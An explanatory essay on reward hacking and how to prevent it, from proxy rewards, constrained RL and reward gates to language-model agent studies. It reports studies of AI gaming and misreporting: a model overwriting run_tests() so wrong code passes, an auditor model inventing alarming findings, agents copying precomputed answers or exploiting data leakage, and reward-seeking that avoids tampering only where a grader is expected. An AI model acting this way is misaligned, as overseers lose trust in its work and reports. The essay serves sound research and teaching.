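But a hackable reward can still be useful. In the table, following the alarm ranks first of the five policies under both costs. It is also the best of all policies for any c from 4/9 to 20, so a designer who sets c at 0.5 instead of 1 loses nothing if training reaches the optimum. The misranking of the timers matters only if training stops at one of them. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to cause hacking, and that their definition counts even tiny reversals.

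Restricting the set of policies also helps. For any finite set, such as all policies that never randomise, Skalse and colleagues proved that some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies become tied, before any pair is in the wrong order. Suppose the defender has only three policies: always restore, never restore, or follow the alarm. Lowering c from 1 to 0.2 makes always restoring tie with following the alarm. The proxy is then unhackable on these three policies, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer following the alarm to always restoring.

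*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restricts the set even further. It proves that its repaired reward is unhackable over just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. That comparison matters most to someone deciding whether to replace the reference policy, but the proof does not cover any other policy.

Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot example shows how much a designer can leave out of a proxy reward. If the three rooms are worth 1 each, a proxy that counts only two of them is unhackable over policies that only choose which rooms to clean. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is also unhackable. If the last room is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the last one alone. Roughly, a designer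 can leave out details if all of them together matter less than any single detail that the proxy includes.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the main theorem another way and adds a missing condition to the result on finite sets: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. It also extends the main theorem to simulators. If a simulator's dynamics rank policies even slightly differently from reality, the simulator puts some pair of policies in the wrong order. The size of such errors depends on how far ahead the agent looks, which is set by the discount factor γ. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most 0.001 in total variation, a measure of the gap between two distributions. If γ is below about 0.969, no policy can beat another by more than 1 in the simulator and lose to it by more than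 1 in reality.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a weaker requirement, that the proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy. They tested their definition of reward hacking in the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators from Pan and colleagues' study, in the tomato gridworld, and on a language model trained with a learned model of human preferences. In all five, the proxy met this requirement, but optimising the proxy led to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved.

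The definition suggests a remedy, because the correlation breaks down in situations that the base policy rarely reaches. Let r be the correlation, and measure each reward in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's. If a situation takes up 1 per cent of the base policy's time and 10 per cent of the new policy's, it adds 0.9 to χ². If it takes up 50 per cent of the new policy's time, it adds 24.5. The agent therefore trains on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ². The penalty needs to be larger when the correlation is weaker.

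The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on different actions | Penalty on different situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
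| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as for actions | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The glucose results show that comparing actions alone isn't enough. The true reward is the patient's health, but the proxy rewards saving money on insulin. An agent can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so its actions look similar while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The penalty that compares situations instead of actions detects this drift.

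With this penalty, the agents in the traffic and glucose environments closed more than four-fifths of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward. In the COVID simulator they closed only about a ninth of it, so the penalty prevented the collapse but didn't bring performance close to what was possible. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer usually can't do. This is less of a concern for the χ² penalty on situations, because it worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

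The designer still has to supply a good base policy. If the base policy restores only when the alarm sounds, the guarantee doesn't cover any policy that restores even once without an alarm. A base policy that sometimes acts at random leaves more room to improve on it.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the agent against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy, which improved worst-case results in the same five environments. They also found that Laidlaw and colleagues' agents still visited some situations the base policy never reached, because the network that estimates the difference between policies had too little training. Training it longer greatly reduced those visits.

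A second version of Liu and colleagues' method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and shows which weights would hurt the policy most. A designer can use those weights to repair the proxy. This version loses much of its advantage when the true reward depends on other features. Both versions require the designer to choose r, and Liu and colleagues used values from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in glucose.

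### Small changes and sudden switches

Even when a reward has the right terms, a small error in one of them can change the best policy abruptly. At c = 0.10, the best defender restores on every step. At c = 0.11, it waits if the first step after a restore is silent, and restores on only 51 per cent of steps. The lowest possible cost rises only from 0.100 to 0.108 per step.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives the general theory behind such jumps. The value of the best policy changes smoothly with the rewards. If each reward changes by at most some amount, each optimal value changes by at most that amount divided by 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.95 a change of 0.01 in the rewards can change the values by at most 0.2. The best policy also changes smoothly if each state has a single best action and keeps a single one under small changes to the reward. But if two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change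 to the reward can make either of them the only best choice. Xu proves this by slightly raising the value of one tied action and working backwards to the reward that would produce the new values.

Designers can use this effect deliberately. With a perfect alarm, always restoring scores the same as following the alarm when the restore cost c is 0, and raising c to 0.001 makes following the alarm strictly better. An accidental bonus of 0.001 per restore would instead make always restoring the best policy.

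Without a tie-breaker, the defender may become what Xu calls a "clever slacker", which does everything that earns reward and ignores everything else, such as whether it interrupts users' work.

Xu also proves that rewarding the agent for randomness, called entropy regularisation, removes the jumps. In the method's usual form, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/τ), where a larger τ means more randomness. At τ = 0.1, if one of two actions goes from being 0.01 better to 0.01 worse, its probability falls from 52.5 to 47.5 per cent, whereas an optimal agent would stop choosing it. However, the agent still sometimes takes worse actions, even when the difference is clear.

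These results describe optimal policies, which training may not reach. A defender that has settled on always restoring may keep doing so after c rises from 0.10 to 0.11, because switching would save only about 0.002 per step. A larger margin, such as the one at c = 1, gives the learner a stronger signal.

### A limit in place of a price

In constrained training, the designer sets a limit and the algorithm sets the penalty weight. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes this as using several reward functions, one to maximise and the others to restrict what the policy may do. For example, the defender might have to minimise compromised steps while restoring on at most 30 per cent of steps.

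A common method turns the limit into an adjustable restore cost λ, called the Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm sets

λ = λ + η × (share of steps with a restore − 0.30),

or zero if the result is negative. The step size η determines how quickly the price moves. The table starts from λ = 0 with η = 0.2, and assumes that the defender finds the best policy at each price.

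| Update | Price λ | Best policy at that price | Steps with a restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Restore on every step | 100% |
| 1 | 0.14 | Restore on an alarm, or on the second step after the last restore | 51% |
| 3 | 0.23 | Restore on an alarm, or on the third step | 35% |
| 10 | 0.30 | Restore on an alarm, or on the fourth step | 28% |
| 12 | 0.29 | Restore on an alarm, or on the third step | 35% |

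From then on, the price moves between about 0.29 and 0.30, and the defender switches between the last two policies. Over time it restores on 30 per cent of steps, although neither policy alone restores at that rate.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show why a designer might prefer limits to fixed penalties. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying off lava 99 per cent of the time and keeping some energy 99 per cent of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement. With the marker alone, many weights worked. With the marker and the lava, 2 of 49 combinations gave an agent that met both requirements and did the task well. With all three, none of 343 did. A finer search might have found combinations that worked,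 but the number to try grows sevenfold with each requirement.

Roy and colleagues recommend limits on how often something happens, because a designer can judge "at most 1 per cent of steps in lava" more easily than a penalty of 2.5. But if the agent takes a long time to discover how to meet a limit, the weight on that limit can grow so large that it destabilises learning. They therefore rescale all the weights to add up to 1. With many limits, this leaves little weight for the main task, so they also require success at the task.

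The penalty multiplier can also keep swinging too far in each direction. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, the agent breaks the limit if the multiplier reacts too slowly. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an immediate penalty that grows with the square of the violation, while *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a method from control engineering to damp the swings.

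Some swings remain because no fixed penalty can enforce the requirement. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer places and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. From the centre it must move to an outer place, and from there it can stay or return. The agent meets the requirement exactly if it tosses a coin to choose between the two moves available in each place.

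Suppose the agent earns 1 per step in the centre. If either of the two outer places earns more than 1, the agent does best by staying in the better one forever. If both earn less than 1, it does best by shuttling between the centre and the better one, and if they earn the same, it can ignore either. If both earn 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward doesn't favour the right one. So no fixed set of rewards reliably leads the agent to the right policy.

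Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose letting the agent observe the current multipliers and continuing to update them after training. In the one-machine example, the defender would see the current multiplier on restores and respond to it. They prove that the agent then meets every limit in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward, provided that it has learned the best policy for each value of the multipliers and that some policy meets the limits with some margin. The guarantee does not apply if the updates stop and the agent keeps its last policy.

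The designer still has to decide what to count and where to set the limit. A limit of 30 per cent allows the defender more than three times as many restores as following the alarm requires, and a limit on restores doesn't cover reinstalls. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constrained training only moves the difficulty from the reward to the constraints. This is fair, but the experiment by Roy and colleagues suggests that some constraints are much easier to write than the equivalent penalties. These limits also apply to averages, so a defender could restore constantly in one episode and offset it by restoring less in others.

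### Withholding reward until a condition holds

A penalty or a multiplier lets the agent break a rule if it gains enough elsewhere. A gate removes that option by withholding the reward unless a condition holds. OpenEnv includes a standard gate component that returns 0 if a score is below a threshold and otherwise returns the score unchanged.

Suppose the defender earns 1 for each step that ends clean in a 100-step episode, but earns nothing for the episode if it restores more than 15 times. Restoring on every step or every second step then earns 0. Restoring every seventh step stays within the limit and earns about 75, while following the alarm earns about 91 if that takes no more than 15 restores. The limit removes the reward for the first two routines without a penalty on each restore, but it gives the defender no reason to use fewer than 15.

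The threshold has to allow for chance variation in the number of break-ins per episode. A defender that follows the alarm makes about nine restores per episode on average and rarely exceeds 15. With a threshold of nine, it would lose the whole reward in roughly four episodes out of ten.

A gate can also prevent learning. A defender that starts by acting at random restores about 50 times per episode, so it almost never gets a reward and can't learn which changes would help. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a gate stopped reward hacking in a language-model agent, but gives the same warning. It suggests starting from demonstrations, giving partial credit or beginning with easier tasks. In the one-machine example, the designer could begin with a threshold of 60 and lower it as the defender improves.

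Gates work well for conditions that a program can check exactly. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026), language-model agents had to produce files such as spreadsheets and Word documents. The grader read only the text, so an agent could earn partial credit for a file that wouldn't open. In the reported test, training reward collapsed after step 40 without a gate, but rose steadily with a gate that gave invalid files no reward.

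But the check can be too narrow. One of OpenEnv's examples gives no reward to a program that doesn't compile. For a program that does, passing tests counts for 70 per cent of the score and style for 30 per cent, so a tidy program that does nothing useful can still earn 0.3. Another version also requires at least half the tests to pass. The useless program then earns nothing, but a tidy one that fails half its tests still earns 0.65.

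## Does the same pattern appear in language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as an answer, a program or a call to a tool like a search engine. A program or another model then scores the result. Many of these agents learn through GRPO, in which the agent attempts the same task several times and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. If every attempt in a group scores the same, the agent learns nothing from that group.

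### When searches are free

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. At first the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The agent improved until about step 2,000, then levelled off below a published 3-billion-parameter agent, and often answered from memory when it should have searched.

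Verma then gave partial credit using F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the words in the agent's answer match those in the correct answer. With F1 as the only reward, the agent searched far more often than the questions required. Many queries were nearly identical, and accuracy didn't rise with the extra searching. Training later collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600.

Free searches have the same effect as free restores in the one-machine example. One more search occasionally finds something useful and rarely does harm, so the agent has no reason to stop. If each search subtracts w from the score, another one is worthwhile only if it raises the expected score by more than w before the deduction. At w = 0.02, an agent that already has a 90 per cent chance of being right can gain at most 0.1, so making more than five further searches would lower its net score.

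Verma's next reward had five parts, including a charge for searching.

| Part | Effect on reward | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Adds | F1 score of the final answer |
| Grounding | Adds | Whether the retrieved text supports the answer |
| Cost | Subtracts | Number of tool calls or turns |
| Redundancy | Subtracts | Similar or repeated queries |
| Action validity | Subtracts | Malformed tool calls |

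Verma credits the cost charge with stopping the excess searches, but the experiments don't isolate its effect. The F1-only run lacked all four other parts, and the penalty for repeated queries might have stopped much of the searching by itself. Verma started a run that removed only the cost charge, but paused it at about step 250, too early to draw a conclusion.

Some of the agent's failures came from its turn limit rather than its reward. It often ran out of turns on questions that needed two or three searches. When Verma raised the limit to four turns and resumed training, accuracy on these questions rose by about 15 percentage points.

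### More reward, fewer right answers

Verma first added the five parts together. By step 1,000 the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but the share of held-out questions that the agent answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8 per cent at step 500 to 19.9 per cent. At step 1,302 the agent's outputs grew too long and training collapsed. Verma doubled the length limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

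Verma describes an agent that searched a lot to look diligent, but the log records about one query per question at step 1,000 and a grounding score of about 88 per cent. These figures fit an agent that kept its penalties low and quoted what it found, whether or not the answer was right.

Adding the accuracy and grounding rewards together lets the agent trade one for the other. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and full grounding earns 0.3. Losing 6.9 percentage points of accuracy then lowers the average reward per question by 0.069. The agent still gains overall if its grounding score rises by more than 23 percentage points, which may be much easier than finding the right answer. Changing the weights would change how much grounding is needed to offset the lost accuracy, but the trade would still be possible.

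Verma's solution was to gate the other four parts on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − charges),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. It rises smoothly, so an almost correct answer still earns a little for good grounding. In the example, full grounding now raises the reward for a right answer from 1 to 1.22 and adds nothing to a wrong one. That can't make up for getting a quarter fewer answers right.

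The gate also removes the search penalty when the answer is wrong. Twenty searches and a completely wrong answer receive a reward of 0, the same as one search and a wrong answer, so extra searches again go unpenalized on questions the agent can't answer. A designer could apply the gate only to the grounding bonus and penalize every search, but then the response to a hard question with the smallest penalty would be to give up without searching.

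In a later comparison, an agent trained on the plain sum did worse than the gated agent but didn't collapse. The gate therefore seems to improve what the agent learns, but the collapse probably had other causes too. The finished agent beat the 3-billion-parameter agent on some tests and lost to it on others.

### Should the agent answer or abstain?

An agent that answers questions has two constant policies available, always guessing and always saying that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most tests encourage guessing because a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. It proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t and setting the penalty for a wrong answer based on t.

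Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). An agent that is right with probability p gains from answering if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. An agent that is 80 per cent confident then expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 from answering, while one that is 70 per cent confident expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should abstain.

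The table gives the average reward per question for an agent that is 90 per cent sure of half its answers and 30 per cent sure of the rest, with both estimates accurate.

| Policy | No penalty | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty of 19 (t = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 0.60 | −0.60 | −7.00 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only when 90% sure | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.50 |

Always guessing is best when there is no penalty. With a penalty of 19, the agent should answer only if it is more than 95 per cent sure, and it never is, so always abstaining is best. Answering selectively beats both constant policies when the penalty is between 0.43 and 9, just as following the alarm beats both constant policies when the restore cost is between 0.2 and 20.

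A penalty that suits a trained agent can still prevent a new one from learning. If an agent starts with a 20 per cent chance of being right on each question, answering at a penalty of 3 earns −2.2 on average, so training pushes it towards abstaining. Once every attempt in a group abstains, all the rewards are 0 and GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. Similarly, Li and Shi's agents stopped acting when they received only penalties. For an agent that starts at 20 per cent accuracy, the penalty would have to start below 0.25 and rise as accuracy improves, like the crash penalty for a car that is learning to drive.

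Always raising an alarm is another constant policy. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked, then for finding a behaviour they had planted. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it hadn't established.

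They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, which proved harder to exploit. They also had to include models with no hidden behaviour, because if every model in training has one, an auditor loses nothing by reporting one each time. With these harmless models making up half of each training batch, the auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, scored 68.0 for audit quality.

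### Penalising flagged attempts or discarding them

In coding tasks, an agent may be able to change the test that determines its reward. Researchers built such a loophole into a set of medium and hard programming problems and trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on them with GRPO. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but not that the model could replace this function by defining another with the same name.

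Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in only 0.09 per cent of its answers. In every run it discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, it replaced the test to pass off a wrong solution as correct in 79 per cent of evaluation cases, and in another 14 per cent it replaced the test even though its solution was correct. The evaluation used ten different names for the test function, so the behaviour wasn't tied to one name. A model trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never did this.

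The researchers compared two ways of using a detector that flags exploits during training. One subtracted a penalty from the reward of each flagged attempt. The other discarded flagged attempts so they didn't affect the update.

With a perfect detector, the penalty reduced the exploit rate to about 0 per cent and discarding reduced it to 0.9 per cent. Both methods also produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Discarding was probably less effective because it removed only the successful exploits. Attempts that replaced the test but also solved the problem kept their full reward, so training could still reinforce replacing the test.

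The penalty still prevented exploits better when detectors were less accurate. Exploits rose above 20 per cent in only one run with a penalty, compared with four where flagged attempts were discarded. However, at the same detector accuracy, discarding reduced programming ability by about 2.3 percentage points less than the penalty did. Wrongly penalising a solution trains the model to avoid good code, whereas the model learns nothing from a solution that is wrongly discarded. Each setting had only three runs, and their results varied widely.

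The penalty's one failure can be explained with break-even arithmetic. A correct solution earned 3, correct formatting earned 0.5, and the penalty for a flagged exploit was 3. The detector in this run was right 90 per cent of the time. An exploit therefore earned 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, an average of

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

An honest but wrong solution earned 0.5 for formatting, so exploiting the loophole was still better than failing honestly. To make exploitation worse, the penalty has to exceed 3/0.9, or about 3.33. If the detector also wrongly flags one honest failure in ten, the break-even penalty is 3/(0.9 − 0.1) = 3.75. The researchers suggested 4, which is enough in either case but would take more reward from correct solutions flagged by mistake than a smaller penalty would.

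Dividing by the detection rate resembles the Minmax penalty of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, which is also larger when the agent's choice has less effect on the chance of a bad outcome. A detector's accuracy can fall as the model changes during training, so a penalty that is large enough at first may later be too small.

### How often do agents take shortcuts they could ignore?

Researchers planted the programming loophole, and training encouraged its use. Other researchers have tested finished models on tasks that can be done either honestly or with a shortcut.

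Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks in an isolated computer environment. The tasks involved processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files. Solving one of the log tasks honestly takes about eight tool calls. One agent instead found a file of precomputed answers not mentioned in the instructions and copied them in two calls. Thaman used fixed rules to detect such exploits in the record of each run, separately from checking whether the result was correct.

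Exploit rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 per cent. The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples after its initial training, exploited shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5).

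This gap is consistent with reinforcement learning encouraging exploits, but doesn't prove that it does, because all of the two models' later training differs. Thaman found differences in the same direction among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although those models differ in even more ways. The rates for individual kinds of task deserve less weight, because some are as low as 0.4 per cent, while a single exploit at the stated sample sizes should produce a rate of at least 1 per cent.

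Exploits became more common when tasks were harder to complete honestly. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts, raising the typical number of tool calls in a successful honest run from 12 to 23. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 0.6 to 3.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent for R1-Zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had used no shortcuts on the standard tasks, used them in 1.8 per cent of the harder ones. That increase is too small to be reliable by itself, but the pattern across all the models is clear. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on harder ones.

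Thaman also made the shortcuts harder to use by restricting access to files, checking each step and protecting the grader. These changes reduced exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of cases, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. A designer who can close a shortcut with so little loss of success does not need to work out how large a penalty would deter it.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates when the shortcut was in the data. Seven agents built models to predict values in a table, with the goal of improving their score on a public test set. A hidden test set then showed whether the improvement was real. In two of the three tasks, the agent could make useful predictions honestly but score better by using overlap between the training and test data. The third task had random labels, so an honest agent could only report that there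 was nothing to predict.

One of the tasks with overlap had records from many users or devices. Each record's value was the sum of a part that its features predicted, a fixed offset for its user or device, and some noise. The features did not predict the offset, but an agent could estimate it by averaging that user's values in the training data. This worked on the public test set, which had the same users, but failed on the hidden set, which had new ones.

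Two language-model judges classified 57.1 per cent of runs across two prompts as reward hacking. The rate was 60.2 per cent when the prompt asked only for a good score and 54.0 per cent when it included a rule against overlap and similar shortcuts. The rule cut GPT-5.4's rate from 62.2 to 37.8 per cent, but most other agents' rates changed little. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it didn't help.

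The rate under the plain prompt is open to dispute because that prompt didn't tell the agent that future records would come from different users. If they came from the same users, averaging each user's past values would be a sensible method. The 54.0 per cent rate is stronger evidence because those agents had been warned.

| Task | Runs classified as reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Same users in training and test data | 82.5% |
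| Near-duplicate records in training and test data | 72.5% |
| Random labels | 16.3% |

Inactivity made one agent look better than it was. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest overall rate, 20.8 per cent, but in 99 of its 178 judged runs it recorded no experiments at all. Among the runs in which it did, the rate was 46.8 per cent. (Agents that pass other benchmarks while doing nothing raise the same problem for evaluation.)

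The two benchmarks' rates aren't comparable. Thaman counted actions such as reading answer files or faking results, while Prasad and colleagues counted predictions that relied on a flaw in the data. The agents in the second benchmark were also explicitly told to raise a score.

### Old gridworlds in text form

In 2017 Leike and colleagues published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small grid tasks for testing reinforcement-learning agents. In some tasks, the agent receives a reward while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the grids to text and gave them to language models. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions but didn't explain the goal.

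One task, Boat Race, has the same kind of flaw as CoastRunners. The agent should complete laps of a track, but it earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can also collect reward by stepping on and off a single arrow. The table compares two large models, used without further training, with smaller Qwen2.5 models that Çağatan and Zhao trained on the task with GRPO.

| Model | Typical behaviour | Observed reward | Hidden score |
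|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Fell into a two-tile loop | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Completed laps | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, after training | Two-tile loop | About 22 | About 0 |

The Qwen2.5 models scored near the minimum on both measures before training, so training created the gap between the two measures. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the loop to poor exploration. In their account, the models find the nearest reward immediately, GRPO reinforces collecting it, and the models never try a full lap.

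The observed reward also gives the models little reason to switch. A trained model that stays in the loop earns about 22 and one that completes laps earns about 24, although their hidden scores differ by almost 50. Better exploration might uncover the laps, but a designer who wants agents to prefer them should make the difference in reward larger, for example by rewarding each arrow only once per lap.

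Telling a model the goal helped but wasn't enough. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score rose from −9.1 with the standard prompt to 22.0 when the prompt told it to complete laps.

In Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal without entering the water. It loses one point per step, and both the goal and the water end the episode, so an agent that can't find the goal loses fewer points by entering the water early than by wandering. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water, apparently misidentifying it as the goal. One training run with a 14-billion-parameter model produced an agent that reached the real goal, but other runs at that size didn't.

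The Absent Supervisor task has a short route that brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score counts the penalty either way. GPT-5-mini took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, and got an observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4. A trained 14-billion-parameter model did better on both measures, with an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, but the gap between its two scores was about as large.

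On these tasks, Çağatan and Zhao tried crediting individual steps instead of whole episodes, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its own history and rewarding it for varied outputs. None of these removed the shortcuts. A small bonus for variety had no visible effect, and one ten times larger made the model's text incoherent. Like pushing a car at random to get it out of a valley, varying individual words is a poor way to discover a lap.

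### Does varied training encourage reward-seeking?

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would score well and acts on the answer. An agent can hack a reward without any idea of what a reward is, as the CoastRunners boat did. A reward-seeking model may decide not to tamper with a test because it expects a grader to notice, but it might tamper if it expected no grader or a careless one. Meinke considers reward-seeking common in current models.

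Penalties can produce good behaviour both in a model that has learned an aversion to a particular shortcut and in a reward-seeking model. The first may avoid the shortcut everywhere, but the second avoids it only where it predicts a penalty.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

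A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each environment has its own trick that earns full reward, and a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards also earns full reward. At the start, each trick is 100 times as likely as the general strategy. Training consists of 60 updates in total, each of which multiplies the weight of whatever earned reward by 1.1.

| Number of environments | Updates per trick | Updates for the general strategy | More likely after training |
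|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | The trick, by 100 to 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | The trick, by about 6 to 1 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 | The general strategy, by about 1.2 to 1 |

Training reinforces each trick only in its own environment, but it reinforces the general strategy in all of them. The calculation assumes that a trick and the general strategy earn exactly the same reward and that the tricks have nothing in common. Varied environments would also favor an honest general skill, such as careful programming, so the outcome also depends on which general strategy earns more reward.

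Varied environments also defend against narrow shortcuts, since a two-tile loop is useless on a different track. If the prediction is right, this defence may replace many narrow tricks with one that is harder to detect.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, and later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The two models differ in many ways besides the variety of their training, so the failed replication neither confirms nor refutes the prediction.

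## Which tests reveal a degenerate policy?

Researchers discovered many of these shortcuts only by watching a trained agent behave oddly. A designer can find some of them before training by running a few simple policies. Other tests show whether a trained agent has learned the task or only a routine.

### Scoring simple policies before training

The designer first writes a competent rule, a policy that does the task sensibly but not necessarily optimally. The designer then compares its return with those of every constant action, random actions and short repeating cycles. The table shows the cost per step in the one-machine example.

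| Policy | c = 0.1 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always restore | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Never restore | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Restore at random on half of steps | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Restore every second step | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Restore every third step | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Restore on alarm | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The environment fails at c = 0.1 because always restoring loses less (0.10) than following the alarm (0.19). It passes at c = 1 because following the alarm loses about half as much as the best timer.

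Testing only policies that always take the same action isn't enough. Those tests would have missed that a defender could avoid the extra penalty for consecutive restores by restoring every second step. Testing two-step cycles would have revealed this.

With two actions, there are only 23 different cycles of up to six steps, if the starting point doesn't matter. CAGE 2 has 145 actions, which give 10,440 ways to alternate between two of them and about a million three-step cycles. A designer can test all 145 policies that repeat a single action, but has to sample or search the longer cycles.

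The test can wrongly fail an environment if the competent rule isn't good enough. At c = 0.15, always restoring costs 0.15, while restoring on every second step and on any alarm in between costs 0.13, so the environment does reward a defender for using the alarm. The environment would still fail the test if the competent rule were just to follow the alarm, which costs 0.20.

The comparison should use the same discount factor and episode length as training, because both can reduce costs that come late in an episode. At c = 0.1, following the alarm for 100 steps has an average total cost of about 19, with a standard deviation of about 9, while always restoring has a total cost of 10. One episode is too few to distinguish the two policies reliably, but 25 are enough.

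### One button for a whole game

Constant-action baselines have been part of Atari research since the games became a standard test. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) compares five versions of a learning agent with three simple policies on 55 games. One policy acted at random, another held a single joystick action for the whole game, and the third held one action 95 per cent of the time and otherwise acted at random. For the last two, the paper reports the best action's score.

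| Game | Best learner | One action held | One action held 95% of the time | Random | Human beginner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 987 | 650 | 338 | 288 | 620 |
| Seaquest | 665 | 160 | 451 | 108 | 156 |
| Boxing | 44 | −25 | −10 | −1 | −2 |
| H.E.R.O. | 6,459 | 0 | 148 | 712 | 6,087 |
| Zaxxon | 3,365 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 820 |

A policy that repeated one action outscored the human beginner in Asterix and, narrowly, in Seaquest. Without that comparison, a learner that scored 600 in Asterix might have seemed nearly as good as the human. The learners beat all three simple policies in 40 of the 55 games.

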